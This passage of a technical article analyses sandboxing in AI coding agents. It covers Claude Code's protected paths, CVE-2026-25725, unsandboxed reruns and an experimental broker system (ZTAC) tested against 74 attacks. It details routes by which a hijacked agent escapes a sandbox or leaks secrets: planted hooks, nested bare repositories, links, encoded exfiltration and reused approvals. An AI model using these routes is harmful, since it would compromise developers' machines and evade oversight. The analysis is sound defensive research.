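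### The paths that stay read-only

Claude Code builds its sandbox on sandbox-runtime, an open-source Anthropic package that blocks writes to certain files even when the user has made the surrounding folder writable. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists some of these files, and a user's report on GitHub lists others. Claude Code adds its own protected files to these.

| Kind of file | Protected by sandbox-runtime | Further paths that Claude Code protects |
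|---|---|---|
| Git | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, `.gitconfig` and `.gitmodules` | Files that would turn the working directory into a bare repository |
| Shell and editors | Start-up files such as `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`, and the `.vscode` and `.idea` folders | None listed |
| Claude Code's project files | `.mcp.json`, `.claude/commands` and `.claude/agents` | The `.claude` settings files, skills, hooks, workflows and scheduled tasks |
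| Claude Code's files in the home directory | None listed | Most of `~/.claude`, and `~/.claude.json` |

Claude Code also protects its project settings in the folders above the working directory, because it may load them from there. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a technical guide to version 0.0.65 of the package, recommends that anyone building a substitute keep an equivalent list of protected files. It adds that developers who write their own often forget shell start-up files, git hooks or editor settings.

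Claude Code users can't exempt individual paths from the list of protected paths. Extra write permissions and allow rules don't override the list, and the only way to lift it is to turn off all of the sandbox's file restrictions, which a project's own settings can't do. Turning them off is risky because commands are still approved automatically, and a command could then rewrite a shell start-up file that runs outside the sandbox. People who use sandbox-runtime separately can exempt only `.git/config`.

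Claude Code's rule on bare repositories addresses the method that got past Cursor's first fix, but only at the top of the working directory. Anthropic lists no such protection for subfolders, so it seems an agent could still bypass the sandbox by building a repository in one, as it could in Codex and Zed.

The list also omits the settings folders of some other agents, such as `.cursor` and `.codex`, and Copilot's hook files in `.github`. Protecting `.claude` still helps Cursor's users, because Cursor also reads the hook settings in that folder. A team that uses several agents on one project can add the missing paths to the sandbox's write restrictions.

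These protections sometimes interrupt ordinary git work. If a merge has to replace a protected file, such as a skill that a colleague has updated, git fails inside the sandbox and Claude may offer to rerun the command outside it. The developer should read the incoming changes to protected files before agreeing, because Claude Code will load those files later.

### How macOS and Linux enforce the list

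On macOS, Seatbelt checks a path against the rules when a command tries to write to it. According to Anthropic, the package's rules therefore also cover nested repositories that the agent creates during a session.

On Linux, sandbox-runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch. It reliably protects those files at the top of the project and searches shallowly for the same files in subfolders. It doesn't protect anything that appears later, so an agent that clones a repository into the project can change the clone's hooks.

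Anthropic describes this gap for people who wrap a whole session in the package. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restarts for each command, so it might find a new repository sooner. But Anthropic's documentation only promises protection for the `.git` folder in the working directory, so defenders shouldn't count on the sandbox to protect other `.git` folders.

Like Codex, Claude Code protects a missing file under Bubblewrap with a read-only placeholder, which it removes after the command finishes. If something kills the session first, the placeholder remains, and Claude Code can't save settings at that path. Its diagnostic command, `claude doctor`, has listed leftover placeholders since version 2.1.257.

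A Linux user of sandbox-runtime reported on GitHub that placeholders appeared in the project as device files, which git refused to add. The user confirmed that a proposed change to the package fixed the problem.

To protect against bare repositories, the Linux sandbox deletes any top-level `HEAD` file, or `objects` or `refs` folder, that appears while a command is running. This is somewhat weaker than refusing the write, since the file or folder exists until the sandbox removes it.

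### The settings file that was missing

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a sandbox escape in Claude Code versions before 2.1.2. Under Bubblewrap, the sandbox didn't protect `.claude/settings.json` if the file didn't exist when Claude Code started. It protected `settings.local.json` in the same folder but left the folder itself writable.

| Step | Process that acts | Whose rights it has | What the kernel checks |
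|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious code in the sandbox creates the missing settings file with an agent hook in it | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | May this process create a file here? No rule covers the file, so yes. |
| 2 | Claude Code restarts and reads its settings | The developer's, in full | May Claude Code read the file? Yes. |
| 3 | Claude Code runs the hook | The developer's, in full | May Claude Code start this program? Yes. |

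Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. The public record followed on 6 February 2026 and listed no known exploitation. GCVE (2026) links to the vendor's advisory, GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf. The flaw didn't affect macOS users, because Claude Code doesn't use Bubblewrap there.

Wiz's *CVE-2026-25725* gives two severity scores, 10.0 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.7 under CVSS 4.0. The details in OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) help explain the lower score, which assumes that an attack needs some condition on the victim's machine and passive involvement from the user. Both assumptions are accurate, but these requirements are easily met because a project that has never had shared Claude Code settings lacks the settings file, and developers restart the program often.

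According to the engineering post, established isolation mechanisms held up across Anthropic's products, while the company's own code around them failed. This case fits that pattern because Bubblewrap enforced the rules it received, but those rules were wrong.

### Project settings read too early

Anthropic also describes flaws that involved no sandboxed command. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three ways to make Claude Code run code before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put an agent hook in a repository's `.claude/settings.json`. When a developer cloned the repository and started Claude Code there, the hook ran because the program read the project's settings before it displayed the trust prompt.

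In all three cases, Anthropic fixed the flaw by waiting to use project settings until the user had accepted the prompt. The post advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet. The GitSpawn findings later showed that Anthropic hadn't fully applied this advice to git settings.

### Sockets, Docker and stored credentials

Claude Code's sandbox is meant to block commands from using Unix sockets unless the user allows particular sockets or all of them. Anthropic warns that allowing Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host. This warning was already in its October 2025 documentation, nine months before Pillar Security published its findings about Docker in other agents.

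On Linux, a developer may have this exposure without making any exception if the optional seccomp filter is missing. Administrators can prevent Claude Code from starting when its sandbox is unavailable, but that setting checks for required packages, so it probably doesn't catch a missing filter. Administrators should therefore deploy the filter along with Bubblewrap.

Commands could also reach local services through Claude Code's network proxy. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address a permitted hostname resolved to, even one on the developer's own machine. It now refuses hostnames that resolve only to such addresses, except `localhost` names. The check doesn't apply when a company's own proxy resolves the hostname, so that proxy needs an equivalent rule.

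Access tokens stored in files are a simpler target, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. Anthropic's engineering post describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so little indicated an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leak.

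Users can deny commands access to a credential or mask it. A command sees a placeholder for a masked credential, and the proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real token into requests to approved hosts. As with ssh-agent, a hijacked command can still use the token but can't copy it. If the user doesn't list hosts for a token, the proxy can send it to every permitted domain, so listing them is safer. On macOS, masking a file just blocks access to it.

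### Commands that leave the sandbox

Docker's command-line program doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who need it commonly exclude it from the sandbox. An excluded command runs with the user's full access and no network filter. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* suggested excluding every Docker command. The example in the current documentation excludes only Docker Compose, which starts a project's containers from a configuration file.

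Even with that exclusion, the agent can edit the configuration file and then use Docker Compose to act on it outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns of the same risk in excluding a script in the workspace. Excluded commands still go through the permission system, but an allow rule can let them run without a prompt.

Claude Code limits when an exclusion applies. If the agent chains several commands, the whole line stays in the sandbox unless every command matches an exclusion. A redirect to a file also keeps the line in the sandbox. These checks stop an agent from running an unrelated command outside the sandbox by attaching it to an excluded one, but they don't make the excluded command safe.

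The agent can also ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Who decides depends on the permission mode.

| Permission mode | Who decides on the rerun |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting edits | The user, through a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed |
| Auto | A classifier, which is a separate model |
| Bypassing permissions | Nobody |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses |

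In Claude Code, an allow rule that matches a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox, without a prompt. A developer who allowed a download tool to avoid repeated prompts has therefore also allowed it to run unsandboxed. Codex's allow rules have a similar effect, and users of either product can easily miss it. Claude Code users can prevent this by adding a rule that always asks before an unsandboxed rerun, which overrides the allow rule and applies even when the user is bypassing permissions.

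The classifier in auto mode is a weaker check than the kernel. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions, where the agent does more than the user wanted. That figure doesn't measure how well it handles requests that an attacker has written to look reasonable.

According to the engineering post, Claude Code has a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides whether to run each command inside it. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine and had no such process. Anthropic later moved the part that directs the agent outside the virtual machine but kept code execution inside. It made the change because users had no agent to help them when the virtual machine failed.

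### What an organisation can forbid

Administrators can set most of these choices in managed settings, which developers can't override.

| Route | What an administrator can do | What developers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Running without a sandbox | Turn the sandbox on and make Claude Code exit if it can't start | Type commands themselves in an ordinary terminal |
| Rerunning a command outside | Turn off reruns | Run the failed command themselves |
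| Excluded commands | Make Claude Code ignore exclusions in a repository's files | Add exclusions in their own settings |
| Unix sockets | Ignore a repository's exceptions, and fix the option that opens every socket to off | Probably add exceptions for particular sockets |
| Turning off file restrictions | Reserve the choice for managed settings | Nothing |

When an administrator turns off reruns in managed settings, Claude Code also treats the sandbox as required and ignores repository settings that would loosen it. This full protection needs version 2.1.285 or later. In earlier versions, a cloned repository's settings could turn reruns back on for a developer who had turned them off personally.

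The remaining gap is the developer's own list of excluded commands, because Anthropic offers no setting that reserves the list for administrators. A company can partly compensate with a managed rule that denies particular commands, such as Docker's. According to the University of Vermont, users can't reverse a managed denial. But the rule matches the text of a command, so it is less dependable than a kernel restriction.

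If a company requires the sandbox everywhere, Claude Code exits at startup on native Windows, so developers on Windows have to work in WSL2 or a container.

### Putting the whole program behind a boundary

Running all of Claude Code inside sandbox-runtime, a container or a virtual machine puts the editing tool, agent hooks and local tool servers under the same limits as shell commands, which closes much of the gap in protection between them. Anthropic recommends one of these outer boundaries for fully unattended work, saying the built-in sandbox alone isn't enough.

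Running Claude Code inside sandbox-runtime requires the user to make `~/.claude` writable for the whole session, because Claude Code writes its own files there. An agent could then add a hook or a tool server to that directory, and it would run unsandboxed the next time the user started Claude Code without sandbox-runtime. To prevent this, the user has to separately deny writes to the files that configure hooks and tool servers. A virtual machine with its own home directory also avoids the problem, provided the user doesn't share the host's `~/.claude` with it.

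The workspace also stays writable in most of these arrangements, so the developer has to check what the agent left behind. Anthropic advises that, after an unattended run, developers review every path that was writable during it and, on Linux, anything the session created.

Some tools may also be impractical to run inside a sandbox. Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's local tool servers out of its virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the machine was updated, and sometimes needed a database on the host. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. A company that runs local tool servers outside Claude Code's sandbox should likewise choose them carefully.

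## A controlled test of 74 attacks

The flaws described so far affected different products under different conditions, so it is hard to use them to compare how much each kind of defence stops. In an October 2026 preprint, Commey ran the same 74 attacks against several designs. One was ZTAC, the experimental system whose git rules came up earlier. In ZTAC, a separate program called a broker checks every request the agent makes and carries out those it permits.

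### The test project and the scoring

All the tests ran on one Mac. The attacker's workspace held a small Python project with a `.env` file that contained a database password and an access key. A second workspace belonged to another agent, and a home directory outside both held an SSH key and a shell start-up file. Every secret was a unique made-up string, so the test could detect it wherever it appeared. Other programs on the machine simulated web services and a privileged local service with a Unix socket.

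Commey assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and used scripts instead of a language model to make the requests a hijacked agent might make. The results therefore show what each design lets such an agent do, but not how often a prompt injection would succeed.

An attack counted as successful only if it achieved its goal, such as getting a secret into a server's log or changing a file outside the workspace. For handoffs, the test simulated the developer by running git status in the planted repository, or starting the planted interpreter, outside any sandbox. Editor tasks and agent hooks need a running editor, so for the five attacks that used them, the test checked only that the file the editor would read contained the harmful command.

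Commey compared four main configurations:

- Direct access carries out every request as given.
- The allowlist accepts only certain paths, git commands and network hosts, and never asks a person.
- The allowlist with a command sandbox also limits the programs that the agent starts. They can read anything on the machine but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and they have no network access.
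- ZTAC uses the broker and can hold a request until a reviewer approves it.

The table gives the number of successful attacks. In the last column, "held" means a request was still waiting for a reviewer, who never answered.

| What the attacks try | Attacks | Direct access | Allowlist | Allowlist with command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach files through misleading paths or git settings | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5 held) |
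| Misuse git options or Python scripts | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2 held) |
| Hand a file to a program outside | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5 held) |
| Misuse the network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1 held) |
| Forge or repeat requests to the broker | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reuse or redirect an approval | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Act without going through the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1 held) |
| Total | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 (14 held) |

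The direct-access column confirms that every attack works when nothing opposes it.

The totals of 56 and 2 somewhat exaggerate ZTAC's advantage. Eleven of the attacks target request authentication or the approval process, and the simpler configurations have neither, so they fail those automatically. Of the other 63 attacks, the command sandbox still failed to stop 45, while ZTAC failed to stop 2.

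### Why the command sandbox stopped the local service

Ten of the attacks reproduce the mechanisms of publicly disclosed incidents, most of which appear in earlier sections. Commey did not run the affected products.

| Incident | Agents affected | Allowlist with command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to a privileged local service, as with Docker | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Stopped | Blocked |
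| Harmful options on trusted read-only commands | Claude Code | Stopped | Blocked |
| Bare repository in a subfolder | Copilot CLI | Stopped | Held |
| GitSpawn | Seven agents | Stopped | Blocked |
| A trusted git command that rewrites the repository's settings | Codex | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Repository under another name | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Replaced Python interpreter | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
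| Editor task | Antigravity | Succeeded | Held |
| Agent hook | Cursor | Succeeded | Held |
| Write through a link in the project | Six assistants | Succeeded | Blocked |

In the local-service attack, a Python script tries to connect to the service's socket. The script runs inside the sandbox, so the kernel checks the connection attempt and refuses it before the service receives a request.

The kernel has no such opportunity in a handoff, because the harmful command runs later, in git or an editor outside the sandbox. In five of the eight handoffs, the agent wrote the file with its own file tool, which the sandbox didn't cover. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file tools also run outside its command sandbox.

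Two of the four stopped incidents overstate how well the command sandbox worked in practice. In the test, git ran inside the sandbox, which therefore also confined the program named in a hostile setting, whereas in the real GitSpawn cases the agent's own program called git outside the sandbox. The Docker escape that Pillar Security reported in Cursor worked only with network access on, and Commey's sandbox had it off. That result is a good argument for keeping the network off, but it doesn't show that a sandbox with network access would have protected Docker's socket.

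### Checking the file instead of its name

Commey attributes many of the known exploits to the gap between the name a check approves and the object that name leads to. A renamed repository got past Cursor's first fix this way. The simplest example is a symbolic link, a file that redirects programs to another path. A rule that protects `.env` won't match a request for `config.txt`, even if `config.txt` is a link to `.env`.

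ZTAC runs the agent itself in a strict kernel sandbox, which Commey calls a cell. The agent can reach files, programs and the network only by sending requests to the broker over a Unix socket. ZTAC deliberately delegates this access to the broker, a local service designed on the assumption that its clients may be hostile.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent | Asks to read `config.txt` and signs the request with its own key |
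| 2 | The broker | Follows the link and finds that the request leads to `.env` |
| 3 | The broker | Applies the rule for `.env`, which requires approval |
| 4 | The reviewer | Sees a request to read `.env` and decides |
| 5 | The broker | Follows the path again, confirms that it leads to the approved file, and reads the file |

When Commey made the broker decide on the requested name instead, five more attacks succeeded.

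Step 5 matters because a link can change after the check. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied agents that check a file or web response and use it later, when it may have changed. Their three countermeasures, which included rewriting prompts and monitoring for changes, together reduced the rate of these vulnerabilities in executed runs only from 12% to 8%. Commey's broker, which doesn't depend on the agent behaving well, walks down to the file one folder at a time and compares the file it has opened with the one it authorised.

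Resolving a path doesn't protect a secret that also exists elsewhere. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) points out that when protected files are under version control, git can print their saved versions. These versions are separate objects in the repository's history, and no permission rule names the paths that refer to them, so a broker would need its own rule for git history. None of Commey's 74 attacks uses this method.

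The agent must also have no way to act outside its sandbox except through the broker. When Commey removed the sandbox but kept the broker, all ten attacks that bypass the broker succeeded. For instance, the agent process read the SSH key directly and edited the broker's records to approve its own commit. Adding a broker to an ordinary coding agent without confining the agent's own process would leave the same weakness.

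### Applying one policy to scripts as well

The broker can check a request to edit a particular file, but a request to run a Python script doesn't specify which files the script will open. ZTAC therefore translates the broker's file rules into a Seatbelt profile and runs every program under it, so the agent can't get around a rule by putting the forbidden action in a script.

A running program cannot request approval, so the profile blocks whatever the broker would have held for review. This is why, of the eight handoffs, the broker held the five that the agent wrote directly and the kernel blocked the three that came from Python scripts.

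To measure what the file rules add, Commey removed them from the profile but still confined programs to the workspace. Seven more attacks succeeded:

- three read the secrets in `.env`;
- three planted a renamed repository, an altered interpreter or an editor task;
- one wrote an automated build file in an ordinary folder, then renamed the folder to the protected `.github`.

This is the most useful of Commey's experiments for vendors because it changes only the rules for particular files. Confining a program to the workspace did not protect sensitive files there, or the programs that would later act on their contents.

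Hard links are one important gap in the Seatbelt rules. A hard link gives a file a second name that is as valid as the first, so a rule for `.env` doesn't cover the other name. ZTAC's broker therefore refuses to start any program while a file in the workspace has more than one name. But Git creates hard links when someone clones a repository from the same disk, so the broker can refuse to run programs in a harmless project.

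### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

Commey found that an earlier version of ZTAC tied each approval only to the request's text. An agent requested permission to read a test certificate through a link, and the reviewer approved. A script then pointed the link at `.env`, and the agent presented the same approval. The broker accepted it because the request's text hadn't changed.

ZTAC now ties approval of a read to the file the reviewer saw, as it ties approval of a commit to the state of the repository. When both ties were removed but the request still had to match exactly, two attacks succeeded. One redirected an approved read, and the other added a backdoor to an approved commit.

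Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found a related problem in Claude Code without any attacker. The user had approved one exact commit command, but a git hook in the test project added every changed file before each commit. In 45% of 20 runs, the commit included an edit the user hadn't meant to commit. Wang then tied approvals to details such as the tool, its arguments and the session, but this made no significant difference because none of those details had changed. ZTAC would avoid this case by disabling git hooks, but the problem is broader, because approving a command doesn't control what other programs do when it runs. The paper is a working draft, and the project was set up to produce the mismatch, so the 45% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

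Removing ZTAC's approval step let 18 more attacks succeed, the largest effect of any change Commey tried. Thirteen of these were among the 14 attacks that the full system had held for review. The other held attack, which used a bare repository in a subfolder, still failed because the broker always specifies which repository git should use. The remaining five new successes were attacks on the approval process itself.

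A reviewer who accepted every request would let through the same 13 attacks held for review. Since people tend to accept most such prompts, a company shouldn't count these attacks as blocked. ZTAC gives the reviewer better information than most prompts do. For example, if the agent asks to write `editor/tasks.json` and `editor` is a link to `.vscode`, the reviewer sees the real destination, but still has to know why an agent shouldn't write an editor task.

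### Secrets sent to a permitted server

Both attacks that defeated ZTAC sent the access key to a server on its list of permitted destinations. The broker scans outgoing requests for secrets and blocked the key when it appeared unchanged, but missed it when the agent encoded it differently or sent it in two halves. Better patterns might catch these forms, but an agent that can read a secret and send data somewhere can disguise the secret in many other ways.

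Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, reached the same conclusion with a different system, in which a program on the host sent approved requests for a sandboxed agent. Without that program, the sandbox prevented all the harm they measured but also blocked legitimate uploads. Adding the program allowed those uploads but also let the agent send out secrets. They wrote that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". A check for complete lines from the secrets file missed the leak when the agent sent only a secret's value.

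Specifying what an upload could contain worked better. An exact specification blocked both test attacks but also rejected harmless differences in formatting. A version that tolerated those differences allowed both legitimate uploads and still blocked the attacks. That result comes from only four runs, and a fixed format suits a status report much better than a coding agent's varied web requests. Commey suggests that no single agent should be able to both read secrets and contact the outside world.

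The broker did better at keeping the agent away from other services on a permitted host. One attack tried to reach an internal service through a different port on that host, and another used a permitted server to redirect the request there. Both succeeded against the command sandbox because the agent's own web requests didn't pass through it. ZTAC permits a host and port together and checks every redirect. But it doesn't check whether a permitted name leads to an internal address, so an attacker who controls that name's address could reach an internal service.

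### What the protection cost

Commey tested 46 ordinary operations, such as editing files, running Python tests and making commits. A simulated reviewer approved every request that ZTAC held for review. The two allowlist configurations had no approval step.

| | Allowlist with command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Operations completed | 46 of 46 | 43 of 46 |
| Approval requests | 0 | 8 |
| Complete workflows | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

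The workflows show the inconvenience better, because one refused step can stop the whole job. ZTAC failed to build with a program that starts another program, create a virtual environment, or commit edited files that hadn't been staged. Only the last has an easy workaround, which is to stage the files first.

ZTAC blocks the altered interpreter by protecting the files that mark a folder as a virtual environment. Unlike a rule based on folder names, this works whatever the folder is called. But it also prevents the agent from creating an environment for legitimate use, which caused the virtual-environment failure.

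The ban on starting other programs would affect far more projects. Compilers, package managers and many test runners need to start other programs, so 43 out of 46 probably overstates how much everyday work ZTAC could handle. Commey introduced the ban because a program left running in the background could change a folder while the broker was using it. An attack of this kind succeeded in all ten trials when both the ban and the folder-by-folder check were missing, but either protection alone stopped it every time.

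The ban is still needed because the broker checks a file's destination and replaces the file in two separate steps, and the write is safe only if no program started by the agent runs in between. Commey says that lifting the ban would require a guarantee that every program ends with the request that started it. Linux can provide that guarantee, but ZTAC has no Linux version.

Speed is a smaller concern. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request later. A Python program takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. These delays are probably hard to notice next to the time a language model needs to answer. But the broker handles one request at a time, so a long test run by one agent would delay any other agents that share the broker.

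### How far the results apply to real products

Commey, the preprint's only author, designed ZTAC, the attacks and the comparison. Building the test suite and reviewing the code revealed eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing attacks had missed. In one, a specially chosen file name became part of the Seatbelt profile and loosened the sandbox. Commey fixed all eight and added tests for them before the final run. The score of 2 out of 74 therefore applies to ZTAC after these repairs, and a new set of attacks might well find more flaws. The code, the attacks and the raw results are public, so other researchers can test ZTAC with new attacks.

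The command sandbox in the comparison approximates commercial ones, but it had no protected paths. OpenAI makes `.git` read-only in Codex, and Anthropic blocks writes to git hooks and several settings files. Codex's rule would probably have stopped the replayed attack in which a git command rewrites the repository's settings, provided the command ran inside the sandbox. Claude Code also protects `.vscode`, so its sandbox should stop a script from planting an editor task there. Neither vendor's published list covers a virtual environment or a repository under another name in a subfolder, so attacks through either would probably still work.

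Commey also didn't connect ZTAC to an existing coding agent. Doing so would mean replacing the agent's file, command and network tools with calls to the broker. The agent would also need permission to contact its language model, which would add another destination to which it could send a secret. The developer's editor is also outside ZTAC, and if it changes a file while the broker is working, the broker's guarantees no longer fully hold.

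ZTAC still depends on a list of files that other programs act on. Commey's rules cover editor tasks, agent hooks, the `HEAD` file that marks a git repository, and Python interpreters in virtual environments. They can't cover a Makefile or test that the agent has to edit, so those edits still need review. If an editor update introduces a new kind of file that can start a program, the agent can write that file without approval until someone adds a rule for it.
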